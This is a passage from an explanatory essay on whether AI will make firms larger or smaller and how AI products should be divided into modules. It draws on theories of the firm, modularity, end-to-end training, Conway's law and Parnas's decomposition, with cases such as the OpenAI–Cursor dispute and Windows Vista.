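Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect larger firms. In their view, the limits on human firms' growth seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly, cannot put everything they know into words, and mostly dislike work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk.

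An AI firm's average costs may also fall as it grows, because its agents generate data as they work and the firm can copy any resulting improvement to all of them. If skill in one market carries over to others, the firm can enter those as well. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge or split their capabilities. As holding many capabilities becomes cheaper and markets come to need similar ones, the economy in the model jumps from many specialized firms to a few large ones. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm may not have market power, and that consumers are not necessarily worse off when it does.

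This argument is weakest on supervision. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Hadfield and Koh say nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing. If they are right, a firm has to check its own agents as well as its suppliers', and its management costs may fall much less than in the example above.

Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to break up firms in some industries. Their argument starts with the cost of connecting suppliers. If every pair needs its own connection, 20 suppliers need 190. If they all use one shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking AI agents to tools, they need only 20. A firm could then bring together many small specialists at little cost.

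The saving is useless if checking the results becomes too expensive. In their model, the cost of checking one job that involves *k* suppliers is:

*v*(*k*) = *b*·*k*^γ + *d*·*q*·*k*²

The first part is the cost of testing each supplier's work. When *γ* is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers, which requires tests that the firm can reuse from job to job. The second part is the cost of making sure that the suppliers' results agree, where *q* is the share of suppliers that need this. The constants *b* and *d* scale the two costs.

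Klein and Wieczorek say that their small, loosely connected firms are stable only if the total cost of checking grows less than proportionally with the number of suppliers, *k*. This condition can fail even when tests are highly reusable. If *b* and *d* are both 1, *γ* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, checking a job costs 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 with 4 suppliers and 4 + 25.6 = 29.6 with 16, which is about eight times as much for four times as many suppliers. So the model favors small firms where each job needs only a few suppliers or where their results hardly depend on one another. Klein and Wieczorek accept that it fails for work such as core financial ledgers, where every entry has to be consistent with the rest.

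Klein and Wieczorek also address the objection that AI makes management cheaper. They start from Williamson's 1967 model, in which each layer of a hierarchy passes on only part of what the layer above intended. If each of four layers passes on 80 percent, 41 percent gets through. If AI raises each layer's share to 95 percent, 81 percent gets through, and a larger firm becomes workable. Klein and Wieczorek accept this for fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, and expect firms there to grow. In law, medicine and software, where knowledge changes quickly, they expect outside specialists to win, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with those changes over hundreds of clients.

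Even in those fields, Klein and Wieczorek predict that a few enormous companies will coordinate the specialists. They therefore disagree with Hadfield and Koh mostly about who does the specialized work. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the outcome.

Hydari and Muzaffar's prediction for vertical AI firms, which sell AI products for one field such as accounting, depends on the task. Customers used to buy the whole product because assembling the pieces themselves cost too much. A general AI agent can now do that assembly, so customers have less reason to pay for the bundle. Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to become component suppliers for tasks where results are easy to check and responsibility is easy to transfer, such as extracting data from invoices. They expect the integrated product to survive where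 the customer needs a judgment that somebody will take responsibility for.

Hold-up can also happen without any change in price. A company that runs a general agent decides which outside tools the agent tries first. It can send work to a tool's competitor, or offer its own copy of a popular tool. A common standard for connections does not prevent this. One example of hold-up is the plugin that Wolfram built for ChatGPT in 2023, which stopped working when OpenAI ended its plugin program.

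None of these three works measures the effect of AI on the size of firms. Klein and Wieczorek make testable predictions, such as that the cost of adding one more supplier stays roughly constant, but their evidence so far is anecdotal. Hydari and Muzaffar's argument is conceptual.

Older studies have linked information technology to both smaller and larger firms. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues found that firms in American industries tended to shrink after investment in computers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, especially if they were already large. Their growth seemed to come mainly from new products, which is not the mechanism Coase described. Both studies cover periods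 before AI agents came into use, so they are weak evidence of how agents will affect firm size.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A 2026 dispute over the coding tool Cursor showed how a make-or-buy decision can go in AI. Cursor became popular partly because developers could choose between models from competing companies. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion, which would make one of Cursor's suppliers a rival of its owner. SpaceX had merged in February with xAI, which makes the Grok models, and wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google (Fortune, 2026).

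SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12 and would give it no new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

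Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Truell had a reason to play down the loss, and current traffic does not measure the value of future models. Still, Cursor had other suppliers, and Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind its models in Cursor.

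Individual developers could partly get around the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. But that would not have restored autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Swapping models is easy in a chat window but much harder in features that a company has built around the supplier.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access when the deadline came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement includes OpenAI's most capable models and stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has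 not explained the reversal.

This is hard to call hold-up, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI used the threat to get more money. OpenAI's stated worry, that a buyer might break its terms undetected, fits Williamson's idea of opportunism better. That worry has no close parallel in the car-body case, because an AI customer can use distillation to build a replacement from the answers it buys, so every sale may help it make its own.

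The case also complicates the usual advice to own what one depends on. SpaceX bought Cursor to have its own coding agent, but the purchase gave OpenAI the right and a reason to leave. Cursor also still relied on outside suppliers after making its own model, Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor has since told committees of the US Congress that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

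### One owner can run many services

Coase, Williamson, Grossman, Hart and Moore explain who owns assets and who directs their use, but not how many separate systems the owner will run. A single company could own ten thousand narrow AI services, or ten thousand small firms could rent the same general model, changing only the prompts.

Neither a wave of mergers nor a wave of tiny firms would therefore settle whether Drexler's model is right. This also weakens TJ and Rose's argument from the absence of a global monopoly, because that absence is evidence only about ownership. A global monopoly could still be a collection of services internally.

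Ownership affects how easily services can merge later. When two companies trade, they need an interface that both can use and a contract that a court can interpret. A single owner can let its services share data in any form it likes, or retrain them as one system without another company's consent. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how the product works, especially how often its parts have to change together.

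## When do products built from modules beat products designed as one piece?

A company that owns every part of a product can redesign them all together, but it often does better to keep them separate. *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) gave definitions that many later writers use. In a modular architecture, each part does one job and the interfaces are decoupled, meaning that a useful change to one part does not force a change in its neighbor. In an integral architecture, several parts share a job, one part does several jobs, or the interfaces are coupled.

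Ulrich compares two trailers. The first has separate suspension springs. In the second, the builder cuts slots in the shell, and the strips of material between the slots act as springs. An owner who wants a stiffer suspension can replace the springs on the first trailer but has to replace the shell on the second.

Whether a modular or an integral design performs better depends on the kind of performance. A tail light's brightness depends only on the lamp, so engineers can perfect the lamp by itself or buy one that a supplier has refined for years. Weight and noise depend on nearly every part, and Ulrich argues that only an integral design can optimize them. Some high-performance motorcycles, for example, have no separate frame, because the casing of the engine and gearbox is strong enough to hold the machine together. That saves weight, but engineers can't change the casing without rethinking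 the structure.

Most products combine modular and integral design, and a part designed as one piece can still serve as a module in a larger product. A tire, for example, works only as a whole but fits any trailer with the right rim.

The two designs also need different tests. Engineers can test the parts of a modular product one at a time and use the final test mainly to find unexpected interactions. With an integral product, they have to assemble the parts before they can tell whether any of them is good enough.

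### The option to keep only what works

In the early 1960s, computer makers designed each new system from scratch, and supporting customers' older programs had become a serious problem. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) credits IBM's System/360, the first modular family of computers, with solving it. Customers could move to a bigger System/360 machine without rewriting their programs, and devices such as disk drives connected in a standard way.

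Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School used System/360 as a central example in their book *Design Rules* (2000), which explains the value of modules with the theory of options. An option is a right that its holder can use or ignore. A modular design gives designers an option on every part, because they can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) gives an example with four components, where each new design is equally likely to add $20 of value or lose $20. Suppose two of the new designs turn out better and two turn out worse. If the product is designed as one piece, the company has to take all four or none, and gains nothing either way. If it is modular, the company can keep only the two better designs and gain $40.

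The same idea gives a general rule. Suppose that redesigning a whole product changes its value by an uncertain amount, which averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* (a measure of how widely the results vary). If the company keeps the redesign only when it is better, the expected gain is about 0.4*σ*. Now suppose that the same uncertainty is split evenly over *J* independent modules. Each module has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*J*, so the total expected gain is:

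*J* × 0.4 × *σ*/√*J* = 0.4*σ*√*J*

If *σ* is 100, a one-piece design has an expected gain of 40. With 25 modules, each has a standard deviation of 20 and an expected gain of 8, for a total of 200, or five times as much.

Designers can also try several versions of each module. Trying ten of each would raise the expected gain to about 770, before subtracting their cost. In a later retrospective on the book, Baldwin recalls a thought experiment based on System/360 in which the modular system could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integral one.

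Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtract from these gains the cost of experiments and the cost of creating the modular architecture. Somebody has to write the design rules, which are the decisions that every module must obey, and check that the modules work together. Suppose engineers test every pair of modules at a cost of 0.1 per pair. With 25 modules there are 300 pairs, so testing costs 30 and leaves 170 of the expected gain of 200. That still beats the one-piece design as long as the design rules cost less than 130. With 100 modules there are 4,950 pairs, so testing costs 495, which is more than the expected gain of 400. The best number of modules in this example is about 35.

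The calculation also assumes that the modules are independent. Baldwin warns that dividing a product before its designers understand how the parts affect each other can make the whole system fail. In a simulation in *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), designs with too few divisions settled early on inferior solutions, while designs with too many kept changing without getting better.

Nobody has found a good way to estimate *σ* for a real product, either. Baldwin says that practitioners kept asking her where to get it and that she could not tell them. The option theory therefore explains why modules can be valuable, but a company can't use it to decide how many to have.

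The computer industry's history after System/360 fits the theory. According to Baldwin, more than 200 new firms had entered the industry by 1980, and 80 percent of them made modules rather than whole systems. She accepts the criticism that this is only one case, and that the modular design came before the new firms but did not necessarily cause them.

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists three purposes of modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. Making complexity manageable matters less when people no longer have to build the system by hand, but the future is still uncertain. A developer can't know in advance whether a new model will be better, so the option to keep the old one is as valuable for an AI service as for a disk drive. However, modules need to be independent,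 and parts that a developer trained together may not work separately.

### Integration first, modules later

Clayton Christensen, Matt Verlinden and George Westerman argued in 2002 that the better architecture depends on whether a product performs well enough for its customers. While it performs worse than they need, companies compete on performance, and an integral design wins because its engineers can adjust every part to the others. Once it performs better than most customers need, they care little about further improvement and more about price, convenience and getting exactly the features they want, so modular designs win.

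Personal computers are a good supporting case. The early computer industry consisted of companies like IBM and DEC that made nearly everything in their own systems. Baldwin cites Andy Grove, who ran Intel, on how this changed in the 1980s, when a customer could choose a chip, a computer, an operating system and ready-made programs from different companies. Grove admitted the customer might have trouble making them work together, but the result cost only about $2,000.

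Smartphones fit the theory less well. It predicts that phones assembled from standard parts would displace Apple's integrated iPhone once ordinary phones were good enough. Phones that run Google's Android, with chips and parts from many suppliers, outsell the iPhone by a wide margin. But Apple has kept roughly a fifth of the market and, by most industry estimates, the larger share of the profits. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2013 that the theory overlooks ease of use, which consumers never have too much of.

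Phones may still not be good enough in this respect, which would fit the theory. But customers would always like more of something, so a theory defended this way predicts very little. To test it, we need a separate sign that a product is good enough, such as customers refusing to pay extra for a better one.

Charles Fine, in *Clockspeed* (1998), expected industries to swing back and forth between integration and modularity. Competition from specialists and the complexity of doing everything push an integrated company to break up. Later, the supplier of one important module gains power over the others and starts to absorb them. Apple's computers are a later example of the return to integration. In 2020 Apple began replacing Intel's processors with its own and put the memory in the same package. Laptops could already handle everyday tasks such as word processing, but many customers wanted longer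 battery life, which, like a motorcycle's weight, depends on most of the parts at once.

A company organized around a product's parts may also fail to notice a new way of connecting them. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. When Canon released a competing machine, engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined it and dismissed it as a copy. The parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they worked together, and Kasper never matched it. Similarly, years of steady improvement to each part of an AI system are no evidence that the system is still divided into the right parts.

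### From pipelines to end-to-end training

AI developers face the same choice when they decide between a pipeline and end-to-end training. A pipeline is a chain of separately built components, each passing its result to the next. In end-to-end training, a developer trains one system on examples of inputs and the desired final outputs, and the system learns its own intermediate steps.

Until the mid-2010s, most machine translation used a pipeline. One component matched phrases in the two languages, another handled word order and a third scored how natural the result sounded. In 2016, Google began replacing its pipeline with a neural network trained end to end. Its researchers reported 60 percent fewer translation errors on average when people compared the two systems' translations of simple, isolated sentences.

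Speech recognition followed a similar course. The usual system combined a pronunciation dictionary, a model of likely word sequences and a component that turned audio into basic speech sounds. Baidu's Deep Speech (2014) dropped the dictionary but still used a separate model of word sequences. By the end of 2017, Google researchers had an end-to-end system that got 5.6 percent of words wrong in voice searches, compared with 6.7 percent for their best conventional system.

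A voice assistant built from separate models can lose information between them. ChatGPT's original voice mode turned speech into text, sent the text to a language model and turned the answer back into speech. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said that the language model in this pipeline could not detect tone of voice or tell several speakers apart, because the text left that information out. Engineers could have added tone labels to the text, but they would have had to know in advance which tones mattered. The pipeline also took an average of 5.4 seconds to answer with GPT-4, while GPT-4o, trained end to end on text, images and sound, took about a third of a second.

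Christensen and his colleagues would expect integrated products to win in translation and speech recognition, since both fell well short of what people wanted. But they would also expect integrated products to come first, and pipelines came first instead. Developers used pipelines when performance was at its worst because they lacked the data and computing power for anything else. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found in 2017 that neural translation still did worse than the older method when training data were scarce. So the theory correctly predicts that integrated products win, but it omits the condition that somebody must be able to build them.

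### Driving

The usual self-driving system was a pipeline too. One component identified the objects around the car, another predicted their movements and a third planned a path. In early 2024, Tesla released a version of its driving software that used a single end-to-end network on city streets, and said the network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

Other developers have moved toward end-to-end training but kept the parts they use for checking. In December 2025, Waymo described a system whose components exchange learned data, so Waymo can train them all together. The system also produces a readable description of the objects and the road, and a separate layer checks the path the network proposes. In January 2026, Nvidia described a similar compromise in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system drives the car and a conventional safety system runs alongside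 it.

Waymo's lead over Tesla is weak evidence for keeping modules. Through 2025, Waymo carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, while Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars. But Waymo also uses detailed maps and more kinds of sensors, and it operates in limited areas, so its lead may not come from its modules.

Automated driving still isn't good enough, so the life-cycle theory predicts integration, and developers have moved that way. The theory doesn't predict the readable descriptions and separate safety systems, which Ulrich's point about testing explains better. An integral system has to be tested as a whole, and fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that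 they were at least as safe as human drivers. A developer who can also check what the system has detected on the road gets useful evidence much sooner.

### Can services survive end-to-end training?

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that AI may well be modular, but that modules will be uncompetitive if people have to specify their roles and interfaces, or even understand them. He says people aren't clever enough to know what the best internal structures look like, so a system that learns its own will do better. CAIS requires each service to do a specific, known task. Ngo points out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

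Ngo says that end-to-end training was already doing better on simple tasks, but he doesn't name any. Translation and speech recognition are good examples. The voice assistant supports both his conclusion and his reason for it, because the information was lost at the interface that people could read.

In his 2019 report, Drexler concedes that end-to-end training challenges the usual practice of building complex products from components with distinct abilities. If it worked efficiently for very broad systems, engineers might lose the ability to identify, train and test the parts separately. But he argues that end-to-end training fits within bounded services. A translation service can be a single opaque network and still do nothing except translate, which makes it comparable to Ulrich's tire.

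This answer is good but incomplete, because it leaves open how large a service will be. A hospital can replace one end-to-end transcription service with another without knowing how either works. But recognizing speech, answering a question and speaking the answer used to be three replaceable services, and now one model can do all three. If services keep taking on more tasks, a "bounded service" could eventually cover most of a company's work, and being able to replace it as a whole would be little help to anyone who wanted to see inside.

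Drexler gives two reasons to expect the boundaries to stop moving. First, he argues that what a system learns in one task transfers poorly to others, citing a 2017 study of similar games. He thought it implausible that training a single system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving. Developers have since come closer to doing this than he expected. Waymo's research model EMMA (2024), for example, is a version of Google's general Gemini model that plans a car's path from camera images.

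His second reason is that a focused component can learn things that a single task rarely teaches. A system trained only on roads may rarely see children chasing balls, which is common on playgrounds. He is right that the driving system needs this knowledge, but a general model can learn it from its other training data and use it when driving, without a separate service.

Applied to AI services, the life-cycle theory predicts that integrated systems will lead wherever AI still falls short of what buyers need, as in driving or long research projects. Where several suppliers already perform better than buyers need, as may be true for transcribing clear speech, buyers should choose mainly on price and fit, and replaceable services should gain market share. If buyers stopped paying for better performance in some task but kept switching for years afterward from combinations of replaceable services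 to single systems trained end to end, that would be evidence against the theory. It would still be evidence against the theory if the single systems had fallen in price, because the theory predicts that modules will win on price.

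## Do systems copy the structure of the organizations that build them?

The boundaries inside a product may depend on who built it as well as on what buyers want. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway claimed that the structure of anything an organization designs will copy the way its members communicate. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. The idea is still known as Conway's law, the name the software engineer Fred Brooks gave it in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

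### Conway's argument

Conway describes a system as a network of parts, with a line between any two parts that exchange something. Suppose one hospital program stores test results and sends them to another that prints letters. Their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface, such as the format of a test result. If the programs exchanged nothing, their designers would have had nothing to agree on. Each line between parts therefore corresponds to a line of communication between their designers. If one team designs several parts, the organization's network is a simplified version of the system's network.

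This part of the argument does not show that the organization shaped the design, because the designers might have first worked out which programs to connect and then talked to each other accordingly. Conway's causal claim depends on timing. A manager has to divide the work among teams before anybody knows the best design, and that division rules out some designs because the people who would have to agree on them have no way to communicate. Conway concluded that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased".

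Conway expected the designs of larger organizations to reflect their structure more strongly. Because the number of possible pairs of people grows much faster than the headcount, managers have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and they often restrict it to the lines of command.

Conway's own evidence is anecdotal. In one example, a research organization assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for the language COBOL, and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the organization had estimated the difficulty of each job before assigning people, and a harder job could need both more people and more phases.

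### A version that researchers can test

The mirroring hypothesis is a testable claim related to Conway's law. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) defines it by comparing two grids. One records which tasks depend on which, and the other records which of the people doing those tasks have an organizational tie, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or the same employer. The hypothesis predicts that the two grids will have entries in the same places. If Bob's task depends on Alice's and Carol's is independent of both, Alice and Bob should have a tie and Carol should have no tie to either.

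The hypothesis is only that the two structures match, not that the organization shapes the system, as in Conway's law. The sociologist James Thompson had predicted the same pattern in 1967, but with the work shaping the organization. He thought companies should group together people whose tasks depend on one another.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save limited human attention. People whose tasks affect each other will run into shared problems, and a mirrored organization gives them communication channels where those problems are most likely to arise.

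### Commercial and open-source software

*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organizations. Some came from small teams that worked closely together, mostly inside companies. The others came from open-source projects, in which volunteers in many countries write code that anyone can read and change. If the mirroring hypothesis is right, the open-source programs should be more modular.

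To measure this, MacCormack and colleagues traced the dependencies between each program's source files. When file A uses a function in file C, a change to C may force a change to A. If C uses a function in file E, a change to E may reach A through C. They entered the direct dependencies as ones in a grid *M* and the rest as zeros. Multiplying the grid by itself gives *M*², which shows the chains of two steps; *M*³ shows the chains of three, and so on. The propagation cost is the share of a program's files that a change to an average file could affect, directly or through a chain. Their small example has six files and five direct dependencies. Once the chains are included, and each file counts as affecting itself, 15 of the 36 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 42 percent.

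| Type of program | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

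The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. MacCormack and colleagues report a factor of up to eight in their summary, but that is roughly the ratio between the highest and lowest values in the whole table, which belong to programs that do different jobs.

The spreadsheet Gnumeric is open source, but its propagation cost is far above that of the other open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40 percent of the changes to it and four people about 70 percent. For the open-source web server Apache, the top four made less than 25 percent. Gnumeric had been written much as a small company would write it, which fits the hypothesis, although they looked for this explanation only after seeing the high propagation cost.

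The sample is small. Companies rarely share their code, so some of the close-knit teams stand in for company teams. Berkeley DB, for example, had an open-source license, but a handful of people wrote it. MacCormack and colleagues matched programs by purpose and size without checking directly that they had the same features. Open-source projects also tend to start later, when their developers can learn from existing products. This is less likely to explain the gap between Linux and Solaris, which developed at about the same time.

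### What causes the match?

MacCormack and colleagues give two explanations for their results. People who sit together can easily use each other's code to solve a problem, so connections between parts of the program may accumulate without anybody planning them. Alternatively, the leaders of open-source projects may choose a modular design because volunteers can't contribute to a program if they have to understand all of it.

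They also suggest that volunteers may choose to join modular projects. Tangled projects would then stay small and be left out of a study of successful ones, and the design would be determining the organization. Gnumeric's history is consistent with this. Its number of contributors per year fell from over 50 to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues think its tangled design may have put people off. Gnumeric could therefore support either Conway's account or the reverse.

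Colfer and Baldwin's review covers far more cases, drawing on 142 studies that examined both technical dependencies and organizational ties. Of these, 68 tested whether the two matched, and 74 tested whether projects did better when they did. Among studies of the first kind within firms and industries, 70 percent found strong evidence of mirroring, 22 percent found partial evidence and 8 percent found none. These percentages count studies and do not measure how close the match was. The sample is also not random, since software, cars and semiconductors make up about half of it.

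For open collaborative projects, by contrast, 56 percent of the studies that looked for a match did not support the hypothesis. This is compatible with the results for Linux and GnuCash, because a loosely organized project can produce a more modular program than a company does and still have many connected parts whose authors never talk. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools make this possible. A contributor can read someone else's code and test a change against it without contacting the author, so the code carries information that Conway expected to pass between people.

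### Windows Vista

A company's structure may also affect how well its product works. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied 3,404 compiled files, totaling more than 50 million lines of code, from Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. To predict which files would be prone to failure in the six months after release, they calculated eight organizational measures for each file, such as how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and the level in the hierarchy of the manager whose staff made most of the edits.

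They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87 percent of the files the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84 percent of all the failure-prone files. Models based on the code's complexity, its dependencies, how much it had changed, how much of it the tests had covered, or how many bugs had turned up before release all did worse. Of the files flagged by the test-coverage model, 84 percent were failure-prone, but it flagged only 54 percent of all the failure-prone files.

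Organization may not have caused the failures, since a difficult file may both need many engineers and fail often. One of the eight measures, the number of times people edited the file, also appears in the model based on code changes, so the comparison does not cleanly separate organization from code. The study also did not test whether Vista's structure matched Microsoft's. It does give some reason to think that a part is more reliable when one group is clearly responsible for it.

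### When the match breaks down

Some companies do well by mirroring only partially. A company that assembles a complex product may leave most of the work on the parts to suppliers but keep enough technical knowledge to coordinate them. Colfer and Baldwin think this is the better strategy where technology changes quickly, because a firm that knows only its own module can miss a new way of connecting the modules. They call this danger the mirroring trap. Kasper's failure to understand Canon's machine is an example.

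Two other studies suggest that mirroring holds best for settled technology. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 components and the supply relationships behind them at three air-conditioning firms. Firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely connected components, as the hypothesis predicts, but only when the component's architecture was stable. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that the mismatch between product and organization grows when engineers do innovative work, because they misjudge where the modules are and pay attention to the wrong dependencies. AI developers do a lot of innovative work, so their organizations may match their systems less closely than air-conditioning makers' do.

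If organizations shape designs, a manager should be able to get a particular design by arranging the teams to match it. Software practitioners call this the inverse Conway maneuver. *Conway’s Law Doesn’t Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022) observes that more and more organizations try it but don't get the system they want, and attributes this to the properties of the system itself. Suppose a shop's billing program uses the customer database in a thousand places. Moving the billing programmers to their own department changes whom they talk to, but all thousand connections stay in the code until somebody removes them. The maneuver should therefore work better for a new system than for an old one.

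### If many companies build AI services

Conway's argument gives a reason to doubt that the boundaries between AI services will follow the natural divisions of a task. Suppose a hospital buys one company's service for reading scans and another company's service for writing letters to patients. The first service's reading of a shadow on a scan may be uncertain, and the letter should perhaps mention this. But the letter will include that uncertainty only if the two companies have agreed on a way to record it. A single company that built both services might have passed the information on, or might have built one service instead of two.

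This matters for Drexler's claim about oversight. An inspector can examine the interface between two companies, but will find only what the companies agreed to exchange, which may not include what a doctor or regulator most needs to know. People in different companies still have to negotiate contracts and formats, so the human cause of mirroring remains. This makes the evidence from firms and industries fairly relevant, and more relevant than the evidence from open-source projects.

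Public standards could weaken the effect. If both companies follow the same standard for medical findings, their engineers never have to meet, and the people who wrote the standard largely determine what the services can exchange.

Company structure may also leave traces within a single AI product. *Arbiter* (2026) looks for contradictions in system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to a model. In the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the instructions for keeping a to-do list conflict with those for saving changes to code. *Arbiter* attributes this to Conway's law and compares the prompt to the output of separate teams that added features without testing them together. This explanation is plausible, but the paper infers the organization from the prompt. One person editing a long document over many months could produce the same contradiction.

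### If one model does the work, or agents write the software

Conway's argument mostly doesn't apply to the inside of a single large trained model. It requires that people design each part of a system and agree on how the parts connect. In a language model, training produces both the part that handles chemistry and its connections to the part that handles grammar, without any team designing or negotiating them. The argument could still apply to everything that separate teams build around the model, such as its safety filters and the tools it can use.

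It is harder to predict whether mirroring will occur when AI agents write the software. If mirroring exists because people can keep track of only so much, it should weaken as agents become able to read a whole program at once. But an agent's context is limited too, and when several agents share a job, each may have access only to what the others pass on.

Developers have also copied human organizations on purpose. ChatDev, for example, simulates a software company with chief officers, programmers, testers and art designers, all played by language models. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that this imports Conway's law where it isn't needed. In its example, a product manager agent misunderstands a vague request and invents a feature. The programmer agent builds it and the tester agent approves it, because neither remembers enough about the project to object, as an experienced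 employee might. The paper accepts that people need familiar roles to deal with such a system, but denies that the same roles are the best internal structure. It doesn't test this claim, and better memory might prevent the failure in its example without any change to the roles.

Some agent systems may have no fixed structure to compare with that of the organization that built them. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) points out that ordinary software architecture assumes boundaries that engineers set in advance and change slowly, whereas agents can form and revise the connections between components while the system runs. A study of mirroring in such a system would have to track connections within both the organization and the system as they change.

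No published study yet seems to test whether software written by agents mirrors how those agents are organized. *The Specification Gap* (2026) comes close with a controlled experiment on programming agents. It treats the agents as the organization and their shared specification as the communication, but it varies only how complete the specification is, not which agents can communicate.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a more direct test for mixed teams of people and agents. Researchers would map which people talk to each other, which agents delegate work to which, which agents share context, and which parts of the software depend on each other or change together. They would then check whether delegation and shared context help explain the software's structure after accounting for human communication. The paper hypothesizes that they do and calls this the Augmented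 Conway Effect.

Agents also allow an experiment that would be nearly impossible with companies. Researchers could give the same job to a hundred teams of identical agents, choose at random which agents in each team may exchange messages, and compare the propagation costs of the resulting programs. If the teams with restricted communication wrote more modular programs, the organization would have to be the cause, because it was assigned at random. If the programs were equally modular, Conway's law would matter little for agents, at least in programs of that size.

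## Why do software teams split programs into small services and then merge them again?

Conway tried to explain why systems get divided the way they do, but a designer also needs to know how they should be divided. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, approached this by dividing the same small program in two ways. The program indexes lines of text, such as book titles, under every word they contain. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so that "Wealth of Nations" also gives "of Nations Wealth" and "Nations Wealth of", and then sorts the results alphabetically.

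Most programmers would divide this program by its steps. One module reads the lines, one shifts the words, one sorts, one prints, and a fifth runs the others in order. Parnas instead listed the design decisions most likely to change and gave each to a module that hides it from the rest. His version has an extra module that stores the text. Any other module that needs a character has to ask for it by line, word and position, without knowing how the storage module keeps it. He then worked out which modules a programmer would have to rewrite after five likely changes:

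| Change | Divided by steps | Divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The input has a new format | Input | Input |
| The text no longer fits in main memory | Every module | Storage |
| The computer packs characters differently | Every module | Storage |
| The program stores shifted lines in full, not as an index | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| The program sorts gradually, not all at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

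The two versions have five and six modules, so the difference comes almost entirely from where the program is divided rather than from the number of modules. The comparison covers only one program, which Parnas thought a good programmer could write in a week or two. He also claimed his version was easier to understand, but admitted that this was a subjective judgment.

A hospital could make the same mistake with AI services. Suppose it uses four separate services to transcribe a consultation, summarize it, choose the billing codes and write to the patient, and each reads the hospital's record format directly. If the format changes, all four services have to change too. If a fifth service handled all access to the records, only that one would have to change.

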